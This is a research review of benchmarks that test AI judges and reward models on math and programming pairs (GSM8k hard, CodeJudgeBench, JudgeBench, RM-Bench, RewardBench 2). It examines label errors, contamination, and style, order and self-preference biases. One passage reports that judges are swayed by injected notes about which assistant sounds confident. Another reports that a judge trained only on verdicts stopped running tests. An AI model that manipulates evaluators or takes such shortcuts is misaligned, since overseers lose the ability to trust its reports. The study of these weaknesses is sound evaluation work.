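Failing a problem once doesn't mean a model will always fail it. Let *p* be the model's chance of solving a particular problem on any one attempt. If the filter uses a single attempt, the problem gets into the hard set with probability 1 − *p*. The share of the hard set that the same model would solve on a second attempt is then

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / E[1 − *p*]

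where E stands for the average over all the original problems. Take an invented set in which the model solves 90% of the problems with probability 0.99 and the other 10% with probability 0.4. It solves 93% of them on the first attempt. The difficult tenth makes up 87% of its failures, and on a second attempt the model solves 48% of everything it failed. As a judge that guesses on the rest, it would reach 74% agreement.

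The real judges scored 56%, so either GPT-4o repeats its mistakes more often than this, or the judges do worse than guessing when they can't solve a problem. Both explanations are plausible. Rinberg and colleagues have some evidence on the first, from an experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of their three models. They took 145 GSM8K problems that Haiku had failed and had it ask itself ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, answer them, and revise the solution as it went. Haiku fixed only 22.5% of the problems. When the much stronger Opus 4.5 answered the questions instead, Haiku fixed 26.7%.

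Suppose GPT-4o, as a judge, also solves 22.5% of the problems it failed before. To reach 56% agreement, it would have to pick the right answer on 43% of the others, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. This happens when a judge repeats its earlier wrong result, such as 12 years for the lemon tree, and the rejected answer gives the same result.

So the filter lowers agreement both by removing the problems that GPT-4o reliably solves and by using GPT-4o's own errors as the wrong answers.

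### Comparing judges built on other models

A set filtered in this way is hard for GPT-4o and its close relatives, but it may not be hard for other models. Suppose models A and B each solve 95% of GSM8K, and half of each model's failures are shared with the other. If we build a hard set from A's failures, and A repeats all of its mistakes, A solves none of the problems and B solves half. If each model guesses on the problems it can't solve, A gets 50% agreement and B gets 75%. A set built from B's failures would reverse the two scores. Since the models are equally good on GSM8K as a whole, the 25-point gap comes entirely from the choice of which model's failures to collect.

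Findeis and colleagues don't really test this, because all four of their ordinary judges ran on OpenAI models. They also tried Themis, a reward model that can use tools, but it scored between 48.0% and 49.5% on every set they gave it, and they suspect their setup may have been at fault. The best evidence comes from JudgeBench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on pairs built from its own answers than on pairs built from GPT-4o's.

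In early 2025, Vendrow and colleagues tested 24 models on a cleaned sample of 274 GSM8K problems. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o made 4 errors and the November version made 7, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made 1 each. A judge built on a recent model should therefore solve most of the sound problems among the 116, but this would show only that it is better than GPT-4o at grade-school math.

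Filtering also doesn't remove the old shortcut of choosing answers by their style. In every pair, a person wrote the chosen answer and GPT-4o wrote the rejected one, just as an earlier GPT-4 wrote the rejected answers in RewardBench's math pairs. A reward model that favors terse human solutions could score very well on GSM8k hard without doing any arithmetic. A judge that prefers GPT-4o's style would score lower, so the 56% could hide some real ability to check solutions.

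### Wrong answers and badly written questions

If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly will appear to have failed it. A filter that collects failures will therefore collect wrong keys too. If a fraction *e* of the keys are wrong, and the model really fails a fraction *f* of the other problems, the share of wrong keys in the filtered set is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

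This assumes that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. A better filter model leaves a larger share of wrong labels in the hard set. If 1% of keys are wrong, a model that fails 9% of the problems with correct keys produces a hard set in which 10% of the labels are wrong. That share rises to 25% if the model fails 3% of those problems, and to half if it fails 1%.

Findeis and colleagues found two wrong labels in their 116 pairs, which is surprisingly few by this estimate. Their agent correctly preferred GPT-4o's answer on both pairs and was marked wrong each time. The ordinary judges sometimes agreed with the wrong labels, which raised their scores by less than 2 percentage points.

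*KisMATH* (2025) gives a higher estimate for GSM8K as a whole. It sampled 1,000 random test problems, checked those where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the answer key, and found 11 wrong keys and 9 ambiguous questions. At that rate, the full test split has about 15 wrong keys, and a filter that keeps only the problems GPT-4o fails should retain most of them. Findeis and colleagues don't say which part of GSM8K they used, so they may have started from a smaller or cleaner selection. They may also have accepted some answers that a stricter reader would call wrong.

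Vendrow and colleagues found many more problems. They gave 300 GSM8K questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. Only one answer was wrong, but 26 questions were too badly written to keep. In one of them, a farmer has ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty stalls a sentence later. (The counts add up to 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives 5% for GSM8K.)

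The two checks found similar rates of wrong answers, about 1% or less, but very different rates of ambiguous questions, 0.9% in one and 8.7% in the other. Part of this gap comes from the method, since the *KisMATH* check misses an ambiguous question if o3 happens to interpret it the way its author did, and a panel of models is less likely to miss it. The rest presumably comes from different standards for how clear a word problem has to be.

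Vendrow and colleagues have since revised the whole test split. The new version, GSM8K-Platinum, corrects wrong labels and leaves out poorly written questions, according to *SWI* (2025), which uses it. In the original 300-question sample, the cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2. Nearly half of the apparent failures came from the questions and the answer key, but the rest were real, so bad data does not explain all of the last few percent.

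Findeis and colleagues only checked whether the official answers in GSM8k hard were right, so ambiguous problems could pass. The lemon tree problem passes because its official answer, 13, is defensible. But 12 is defensible too, since Carlos has his money back after 12 years and turns a profit in the 13th.

The ceiling of 98.3% assumes two wrong labels and no ambiguous questions, so it is probably too high. For a pessimistic estimate, suppose half of the 116 questions have two reasonable answers, in line with the share of errors that Vendrow and colleagues traced to the benchmark. A perfect judge would get 58 pairs right and about half of the other 58 by chance, which gives 75% agreement. The true ceiling is likely higher, because people who solve every problem by hand should notice the worst cases, but confirming this would require a new check.

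Rinberg and colleagues' experiment may show the same problem. When Haiku questioned itself, it fixed 19% of the problems it had failed but Opus could solve. It fixed about 33% of the 35 problems that all three models had failed, according to a rough calculation from their figures, even though these should have been the hardest. One explanation is that some of those questions have two sensible readings, so a model that changes its mind often switches to the one in the answer key, but 35 problems are too few to be sure.

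Attempts to make GSM8K harder also introduced ambiguity. In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates and changes the names and numbers. In one version they added a fact that was supposed to be irrelevant, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with new distracting facts, because Apple had not released its own. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable ones, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them irrelevant. Many of the others could reasonably change the answer, such as a remark that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers.

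With all the distractors, the drop was about as large as in the original study. With only the 117 irrelevant ones, it was 0 to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A second audit by Opus kept 36% of the distractors instead of 12%, and the two models often disagreed about which ones were ambiguous. Still, the drop disappeared under either audit.

### Problems that models have seen before

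GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model may have seen the test problems during training. To measure the effect, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. They aimed to match GSM8K's difficulty, and people given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 of the new ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

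Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test problems tended to show larger drops (rank-based r² of 0.36), which suggests that they had memorised part of the set. But the leading models showed little or no drop, and even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Memorisation can't explain why strong models do so well on GSM8K, though it can move a weaker model up a few places in a ranking. By January 2025, Scale Labs, part of the company behind GSM1k, had marked its GSM1k leaderboard as deprecated.

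Zhang and colleagues tested models on solving problems. Judges face a somewhat different risk, because the chosen answers in GSM8k hard are GSM8K's official solutions. A judge that has seen these solutions in training may prefer them because they are familiar, even on problems it can't solve. The two mislabelled pairs offer a small check, since a judge that picks the official answer in those pairs is either making a mistake or recalling the official solution.

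Newly written problems would remove that worry, but they are hard to get right. GSM1k started with 2,108 problems, and someone other than its writer solved each one without seeing the intended answer. Only 1,419, about two thirds, passed this check.

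## APPS and CodeJudgeBench: pairs from competitive programming

Findeis and colleagues also needed harder code pairs than RewardBench's, so they built some from programming contest problems. Ordinary judges scored well below the 50% expected from random guessing on these pairs. This leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but judges can only score that low if they are choosing based on something other than correctness. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger set from the same month, also uses contest problems, but the same model writes both programs in each pair.

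### The APPS pairs

APPS is a public collection of programming problems from 2021. It includes unit tests for checking answers, and Python solutions for most problems. Findeis and colleagues used the 310 competition problems that came with a solution, and made that solution the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, they had a 2023 version of GPT-4 attempt each problem until it wrote a program that failed.

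One problem gives a number with up to 200,000 digits and asks for the smallest number that is at least as large and whose digits repeat every *k* places. For 1234 and *k* = 2, the human solution first repeats the digits 12 to get 1212. Because that is less than 1234, the solution raises 12 to 13 and repeats it to get the answer, 1313. GPT-4's program uses the same method, which looks sound, so it must have failed because of a coding mistake, such as an unclosed bracket, or a fault in the testing. A judge that compared only the two algorithms would have no reason to prefer either.

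### Why judges did worse than guessing

The four ordinary judges from the GSM8K experiment picked the correct program in 26% to 42% of the APPS pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 31% and ArenaHard 38%. With 310 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points, so even 42% is significantly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Style is one likely cause. People in contests write for speed, and their code is often terse and unconventional. In the repeating-digits example, the human program replaces Python's standard input function with its own, while GPT-4's program reads the input in the usual way. A judge that favors conventional code would often choose the wrong program. Two of the four judges were prompted only to choose the better text, so preferring readable code was consistent with their instructions.

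Findeis and colleagues suspect the other possible cause, self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favor code that resembles its own. GPT-4 and the models behind all four judges come from OpenAI, but a general preference for tidy code would produce the same scores. Separating the two explanations would require testing judges from other companies, or wrong programs written by other models.

Telling a judge who wrote a program seems to have little effect on its accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added a note to CodeJudgeBench pairs, claiming that the first program came from the judge's own model family. The first program was always the correct one, so a judge that favoured its own family should have scored higher with the note. A GPT judge scored 79.98% on code generation without the note and 79.92% with it. If self-preference does lower the APPS scores, it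 is probably a response to the text of the programs rather than to beliefs about who wrote them.

A judge that scores 26% may still have some ability to judge code. Under the formula from the first section, a judge that recognises the correct program in 10% of the pairs, and picks it in 18% of the others, scores 26%, because its preference for the wrong kind of program outweighs its skill. A high score wouldn't prove much skill either. Reversing every verdict of the worst judge would give 74% agreement, more than any judge in the study achieved, and a judge that always chose the less polished program might do about as well. The APPS pairs leave a lot of room for higher scores, but they measure a judge's preference for certain styles of code as well as its ability to tell whether the code works.

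### Running the programs

Findeis and colleagues then let their agent run the code. They told it to act as a coding expert checking a student's work, think up its own unit tests, and run them. The agent checked each program separately, then chose between them. Agreement rose from 31% to 71% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 38% to 72% for ArenaHard. The team reused the same agent runs with different fallback judges, so similar scores are not always independent results. As on the GSM8K pairs, the code interpreter made no noticeable difference without the step-by-step instructions.

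Some of this gain came from overriding the bad preference. Suppose that running the code exposes the wrong program in a share *h* of the pairs, and that the judge decides the rest as it did before. Its agreement is then *h* + (1 − *h*)*q*, where *q* is its agreement without running code. For ArenaHard, *q* is 0.38, and a score of 72% implies that *h* is about 0.55. With the same *h*, an unbiased judge would improve from 50% to 77%, a gain of 27 points instead of 34.

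If *h* reached 0.9, agreement would be 94%, and current models may already be that good. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad and asked models to judge them one at a time. For a wrong program, the model also had to give a counterexample, a legal input on which the program fails. Without running any code, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found one for 94% of the wrong programs on the easier problems and 88% on the harder ones. Many of those programs came from models much newer than the GPT-4 version used for the APPS pairs, and the older model's mistakes are probably easier to find.

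A pair is also easier to judge than a single program, because the judge can run both programs on thousands of random inputs until their outputs differ. As Deng and colleagues point out, a difference doesn't show which program is wrong, but the judge then only has to work out the correct output for one input, and it can choose a small one. Once a good model starts running the code, it could therefore nearly saturate a set on which ordinary judges scored below 50%.

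Judges that only read code can miss large differences between models. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compares three versions of a small Qwen model, including one trained with rewards from running its code and another with rewards from an AI judge. Each version gets up to 128 attempts at a problem and needs only one success. The versions' scores differ clearly when their code is run, but the gap almost disappears when a judge reads the code instead. With so many attempts, rare judging mistakes add up. A judge that wrongly approves 2% of bad programs, independently each time, approves at least one of 128 bad programs on 92% of problems.

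Earlier work cited in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found that judges that run code and judges that only read it have complementary strengths and work best together.

### When the tests are wrong

Both sets use unit tests to label programs. A program can pass every test and still be wrong, because each test covers only one input. Deng and colleagues used 1,046 submissions to a contest website that had passed all the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Nearly half of the failed programs in their training data scored between 76 and 99, so many of them might have passed a smaller set of tests.

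Tests can also reject correct programs. Some problems have several valid outputs, and a test that accepts only one of them rejects programs that give another. This was a risk for 6 of the 39 Olympiad problems, so Deng and colleagues wrote special checkers for those 6. Contest tests usually also have time limits, so a correct program that runs too slowly counts as wrong.

Even the version of Python can matter. The human solution to the repeating-digits problem converts the first *k* digits into a single integer. By default, current versions of Python raise an error when converting more than 4,300 digits, so the chosen program would crash on some of the largest inputs.

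Lenient tests do little harm to the APPS pairs, since a wrong program that passes is discarded and GPT-4 tries again. Overly strict tests do more harm, because GPT-4 stops at the first program that fails, even if that program is correct. If the tests wrongly reject 5% of correct programs, 31% of the rejected answers would be correct on a problem that GPT-4 solves 90% of the time, compared with fewer than 1% on a problem it solves 10% of the time. The second case is probably more typical, since competition problems were hard for a 2023 model.

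CodeJudgeBench can have both kinds of error. A pair may contain two correct programs, or two wrong ones, since the chosen program only had to pass the tests. A perfect judge can only guess on such pairs, so if they make up a share *e* of the set, its expected accuracy is at most 1 − *e*/2, or 97.5% when *e* is 5%.

### How CodeJudgeBench builds its pairs

The problems come from LiveCodeBench, which keeps collecting new ones from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. Jiang and colleagues turned 1,055 problems published between May 2023 and April 2025 into 5,352 pairs for three tasks.

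- **Code generation (2,103 pairs).** The judge sees a problem and two programs. Jiang and colleagues use JudgeBench's method, pairing a random solution that passes all the tests with a random one by the same model that fails.
- **Code repair (2,409 pairs).** The judge also sees an earlier broken program and its error message, and has to choose between two attempts to fix it. The broken programs are failures from the code generation task, and the tests decide which repairs work.
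- **Unit-test generation (840 pairs).** The judge chooses between two tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output. A model wrote the expected outputs, and one of them is wrong. There is no program to inspect, so the judge has to work out the right output itself.

The two tests in a pair have different inputs, which might create a shortcut. Models probably make fewer mistakes on short, simple inputs, so a judge could raise its score by preferring the test that looks easier. Most of the weaker judges score close to 50% on this task, so they make little use of the shortcut, if it exists.

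Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote answers for all three tasks, and four more models contributed to code generation.

The model that writes the programs affects how hard the pairs are to judge. In a comparison of 12 judges that saw only the code, average agreement was 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A strong writer solves the easier problems every time, so only harder problems yield both a correct and a failed program. Its mistakes are probably also subtler.

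### The 26 judges

Jiang and colleagues had most judges write their own solution before comparing the two answers. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows percent agreement for eight of the 26 judges.

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
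| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 75.9 | 81.4 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 54.0 | 45.6 | 59.2 | 52.9 |

The top five judges in the table all reason at length before they answer. None of the judges without this ability averaged even 60%, including Skywork-Critic, a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge. The much smaller Qwen3-8B beat it by almost 10 points without such training. Training a reasoning model to judge didn't reliably help. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model trained this way, averaged 62.6%, compared with 72.4% for the general-purpose Qwen3-32B.

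Gemini 2.5 Pro was already nearly perfect on JudgeBench's coding pairs, so its 82% on CodeJudgeBench suggests that the new set is somewhat harder. Its 2.2-point lead over Claude 4 Sonnet is slightly larger than the rough margin of error of about 1.7 points. But that margin assumes the pairs are independent, and some share a problem, since the 2,103 code generation pairs come from at most 1,055 problems.

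Jiang and colleagues also divided the pairs into easy, medium and hard, according to how many of the top judges got them right. On code generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.9% on the easy pairs and 62.2% on the hard ones. About 313 of its mistakes, more than four fifths of the total, were on hard pairs. Some judges scored below 40% on the hard pairs, partly because this sorting, like the filter behind GSM8k hard, selects pairs that good judges get wrong, including mislabelled ones. Checking those 313 pairs by hand would show how much room for improvement remains once mislabelled pairs are excluded.

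Running code helped much less on CodeJudgeBench than on the APPS pairs. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave judges a code interpreter and tested them on CodeJudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.5% without it and 66.3% with it, and Qwen3-8B fell from 60.8% to 54.9%. Their setup was different, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. On CodeJudgeBench, judges have no preference for one author's style that running code could override, so any gain has to come from finding bugs, and a judge's first few tests can miss a subtle bug.

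The interpreter became useful when Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write and run its own checks, and the model reached about 70%. But when Deng and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, on data in which 85% of the programs were faulty, their judge almost stopped running tests, dropping from 4.9 tool calls per program to fewer than one. They got better results by giving most of the reward for a working counterexample.

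### Answer order and other distractions

Swapping the two answers changed some judges' scores by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second answer on all three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Averaging over both orders hides this weakness, because a judge that always picks the first answer still scores 50%, but JudgeBench's stricter rule would reveal it.

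Order effects matter more when a judge has to make several comparisons. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues counted a judge as right only if it preferred a correct program to every incorrect one among five attempts at a problem. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B scored almost the same on the ordinary code generation pairs, at 72.9% and 72.4%. Under the stricter rule, they scored 29.9% and 37.2% on programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's sensitivity to order.

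Smaller judges can be very easy to sway. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code generation and got 61% agreement when the correct program came first, but 44% when it came second. They then added a note describing the first assistant as confident and constructive and the second as hesitant. Agreement rose to 93% with the correct program first and fell to 8% with it second, which means the judge chose the first program about 92% of the time, almost regardless of the code.

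The larger GPT judge was steadier, but adding a single sentence could still change its score by more than the gap between the leading judges. On code generation, a note saying the correct program was more detailed lowered the judge's agreement from 80% to 70%, while a note calling that program a refined revision raised agreement to 89%. The increase doesn't show better judging, because the note always pointed to the correct answer. A score of exactly 97.50% also appears 15 times among the GPT results on easy pairs, which suggests that something capped them. The scores without any note don't show this pattern.

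Missing verdicts can distort scores too. Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of pairs, often writing until it reached its output limit. Its listed agreement of 68% to 75% on code generation must leave out the missing verdicts, because counting them as errors would cap its score at about 44%.

Most judges did better when they saw the writer's whole reply, including any explanation around the code, than when they saw only the code. Removing the comments from the code also lowered the judges' scores slightly on average. A hesitant or muddled explanation may be a clue that the program is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge, did slightly worse with the whole reply, perhaps because it relied more on the code.

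### What newer models can do

Zhao and colleagues reported the newest of these scores in April 2026. Without any notes, their GPT judge scored 80.0% on code generation, 82.9% on code repair and 77.5% on test generation, close to Claude 4 Sonnet's results from 2025. They tested it only with the correct answer first, so part of its score may reflect a preference for that position. The comparison that Jiang and colleagues published at a conference in July 2026 still covered 26 judges.

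Models have since become much better at contest programming. *JURIST* (2026), a study of judges that choose among several programs, used four DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem. A randomly chosen solution was correct 76.0% of the time, and at least one of the four was correct on 87.0% of the problems. A judge trained for the task picked a correct solution on 84.7% of them, only 2.3 points below a perfect judge's score.

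Deng and colleagues ran a similar test on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main international contest for school students. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, revise its programs using advice from a judge they had trained. The model's expected score was 385 points with the judge's advice, above the gold-medal threshold, and 335 points with feedback from the official grader, below it. Stronger models are now available.

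AI judges have also become more accurate on single programs. On the harder problems of the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 82% of programs, and the best model in the comparison on 91%. Two thirds of the programs were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 67%. Pairs should be easier, because the judge only has to pick the correct program out of two, so the best current judges would probably score well above 82% on CodeJudgeBench, even if they had never seen its problems.

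Newer judges may well have seen CodeJudgeBench's problems in training, because the latest ones date from April 2025. Jiang and colleagues plan to keep adding problems. But each new pair needs a model that solves a problem on one attempt and fails it on another, and such problems become harder to find as models improve.

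## JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2: three attempts to restore difficulty

CodeJudgeBench covers only programming, but researchers also built broader replacements for RewardBench. JudgeBench and RM-Bench came out in 2024, and RewardBench 2 followed in 2025. Scores on all three started well below those on RewardBench. An 8-billion-parameter reward model has since scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, leaving little headroom, and o3-mini judged every coding pair in JudgeBench correctly within months of the benchmark's release. RewardBench 2 has best kept its difficulty so far, but it has only 183 math questions and no code section.

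### JudgeBench: hard questions and a single author

GPT-4o wrote both answers in each of JudgeBench's 350 pairs, which makes them same-source pairs. Tan and colleagues decided against using several models because a weak model's mistakes might be too easy to spot, a judge might recognise the stronger model by its writing, and judges tend to favour answers from their own model.

They also chose harder questions than RewardBench's. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with up to ten options each. The reasoning and math questions come from LiveBench, which includes logic puzzles and competition problems and adds new material every month so that models are less likely to have seen it. The coding problems come from LiveCodeBench, which also supplied CodeJudgeBench's. Tan and colleagues were wary of old material. They suspected that reward models scored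 so high on RewardBench's reasoning pairs because developers often train them on PRM800K, the dataset behind its math section.

JudgeBench has 154 knowledge pairs, 98 reasoning pairs, 56 math pairs and 42 coding pairs. Math and code together make up 28% of the set. One pair is worth 0.29 points of the overall score, but 1.8 points of the math score and 2.4 points of the coding score.

The table shows how many pairs each of six judges got wrong, calculated from the percentages Tan and colleagues report. The five language models all used the ArenaHard prompt, and the last row is a reward model.

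| Judge | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Math (56) | Coding (42) | All (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 45 | 14 | 17 | 152 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 | 33 | 19 | 15 | 125 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 17 | 11 | 3 | 94 |
| o1-preview | 52 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 86 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 50 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 67 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 62 | 33 | 9 | 21 | 125 |

On JudgeBench, GPT-4o made 76 errors on knowledge questions and 76 on everything else, while o3-mini made 50 and 17. A model that reasons at length can work through a logic puzzle or trace a program, but reasoning can't supply a legal rule or a chemical constant that it never learned. So most of o3-mini's remaining room for improvement was outside math and code. It scored 80.9% overall, but it made no errors on coding and only seven on math.

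A perfect score on 42 pairs is limited evidence of a judge's accuracy, because a judge that errs on 7% of such pairs would still get all 42 right about one time in twenty. The score also suggests that few of the coding pairs are mislabeled. If the wrong program had been labeled as better in several of them, a judge this strong would probably have disagreed with at least one label.

The reward models did surprisingly badly on code. Four of the five that Tan and colleagues tested got 21 of the 42 coding pairs right, no better than chance, and the fifth got 23. On math they scored between 64% and 84%. These models score an answer without writing out any reasoning, which was apparently enough to detect errors in math solutions but not in contest programs.

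Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the idea that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They kept questions that GPT-4o got right only sometimes, and they used GPT-4o's answers for both sides of each comparison, which keeps style out of the comparison. But the difficulty of the questions reflects GPT-4o's ability in 2024, and a newer model may solve most of them every time, which is why the set aged so quickly.

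### Reading JudgeBench scores from 2026

Newer papers don't all score JudgeBench in the same way. Tan and colleagues show each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. *RTLC* (2026), a study of prompting methods, counts a single choice of A or B for each pair. Under the solve-or-guess model, a judge that solves a share *s* of the problems has these expected scores:

one order: (1 + *s*)/2  both orders: (1 + 3*s*)/4

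A judge that solves 60% of the problems and guesses on the rest scores, on average, 80% under the one-order rule and 70% under the stricter one. The choice of rule can therefore change a judge's score by more than two years of progress in prompting has.

The stricter rule also puts language models at a disadvantage against reward models. A reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the answers doesn't change its verdict, and a reward model that guesses still gets 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B both scored 64.3%, which Tan and colleagues took as a sign that a specialised reward model can match a much more powerful general model. By the formulas above, Claude would have solved 52% of the problems and the reward model 29%. These figures are rough, since a language model's contradictions also come from a preference for one position, but the two judges were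 probably not equally good.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reports the widest recent comparison. Its system gives a language model a file of instructions for judging, along with checklists, scoring rules and a code interpreter that the model can use when it needs them. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, scored 80.8% on JudgeBench with an ordinary prompt and 82.1% with the system. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rose from 67.1% to 85.2%. The larger model is unlikely to reason so much worse than the smaller one, so its low score with the ordinary prompt probably came from something else, such as contradictory verdicts or answers in the wrong format.

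Chen and colleagues also list 93.1% for OpenRS, a system that gives the judge extra material for each question. When they gave Skill-RM the same kind of material, its score with Qwen3.5-27B rose from 82.1% to 89.7%. This material can include reference answers or a checker's output, which leave the judge less to work out. These scores show how useful the extra material is, but they shouldn't be ranked with the scores of judges that see only the question and the two answers.

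Some of the new scores probably cover more than the original 350 pairs. No whole number of correct verdicts out of 350 rounds to 80.8%, 82.1% or 85.2%. All three scores are possible with 620 pairs, the total when the 270 pairs that Tan and colleagues built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers are included. The 93.5% for Kimi-K3 mentioned earlier also fits this total (580 correct out of 620), which is a better explanation than a score on only part of the set. If so, Skill-RM's gain of 1.3 points with the smaller model is a difference of eight pairs.

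Papers also keep citing old scores. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (March 2026) still described JudgeBench as a set on which GPT-4o and the best reward models reach only about 64%, although Tan and colleagues' 2025 conference paper on JudgeBench already listed o3-mini at 80.9%.

### RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reused the problems behind RewardBench's reasoning section with new answers. Much like JudgeBench, it paired a correct and an incorrect answer by GPT-4o and dropped the problems for which GPT-4o didn't produce both.

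This removed most of the coding problems. Liu and colleagues started with the same 984 HumanEvalPack problems as RewardBench and ended up with 228 pairs. For math, they started with 447 problems from the MATH benchmark and report 529 pairs, without explaining how the number grew. Some problems may have supplied more than one pair. The rest of the set is 129 chat pairs and 441 safety pairs.

GPT-4o then made two more versions of every answer. The originals were long and used Markdown, the markup behind headings, bold text and bullet points. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a plain version, then summarised that to make a concise one. Correct math answers average 319 tokens in the concise style, 500 in the plain style and 720 in the Markdown style, while incorrect ones average 321, 504 and 720. Length therefore doesn't indicate which answer is right within a style.

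Each problem has three versions of the correct answer and three of the incorrect one. Liu and colleagues divide the nine resulting comparisons into three groups.

- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

The easy, normal and hard groups contain the same mistakes in the same problems, so their names are a little misleading. A judge that ignored style would get the same score on each. A judge that always picked the fancier answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as for guessing, so a preference for one style doesn't raise the average. The gap between the easy and hard scores shows how strong the preference is.

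In an example from Liu and colleagues, a correct one-sentence answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66.

When RM-Bench was released, the best of nearly 40 reward models was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaging 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones. It scored 60.6% on math and 54.5% on code overall, but only 28.4% and 30.7% on the hard comparisons. Correct code answers grew only from 503 tokens in the concise version to 664 in the formatted one, so modest differences in presentation were enough to make the reward model favour the incorrect program.

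A judge can also have the opposite bias, toward plainer answers. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct must have had it, because it scored 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones. On a set whose correct answers were all concise, like the human-written solutions in RewardBench, it would have had an unearned advantage over Skywork-Reward.

The best score is now far higher. Chen and colleagues list 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the successor to the 2024 leader, with the same number of parameters. They give no separate figures for math and code, but RM-Bench's overall score is a plain average of the four domains. Even if chat and safety were both perfect, math and code would have to average at least 85.6%, compared with about 58% for the 2024 model.

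A weaker preference for formatting can explain only a small part of that progress. Even if the 2024 model had had no style preference and had scored 74.7% on every group of comparisons, its average would have risen by less than 5 points. The new model is almost 23 points better, so it must also be better at recognising correct answers. How it recognises them is less clear, because MATH and HumanEvalPack have been public for years, and a reward model trained on many solutions to these problems could recognise correct answers without being able to check them.

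### RewardBench 2: one correct answer among four

Several of RewardBench's creators at the Allen Institute for AI also worked on its successor, *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 items in six domains: factuality, following precise instructions, math, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties (questions with several equally good answers). About 70% of the prompts come from people's real, previously unpublished conversations with chatbots. The team compared the prompts with twenty widely used test sets and found no overlap. These steps address contamination, which same-source answers and style controls cannot remove.

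The 183 math questions range from school geometry to college-level chemistry and combinatorics. Chatbot users don't supply answer keys, so the team had to make one. Eight models answered each question five times, and the most common answer became the provisional key. A small language model then compared the other answers with it. Rounding, units and long-winded answers made these comparisons unreliable, so people checked every math item by hand.

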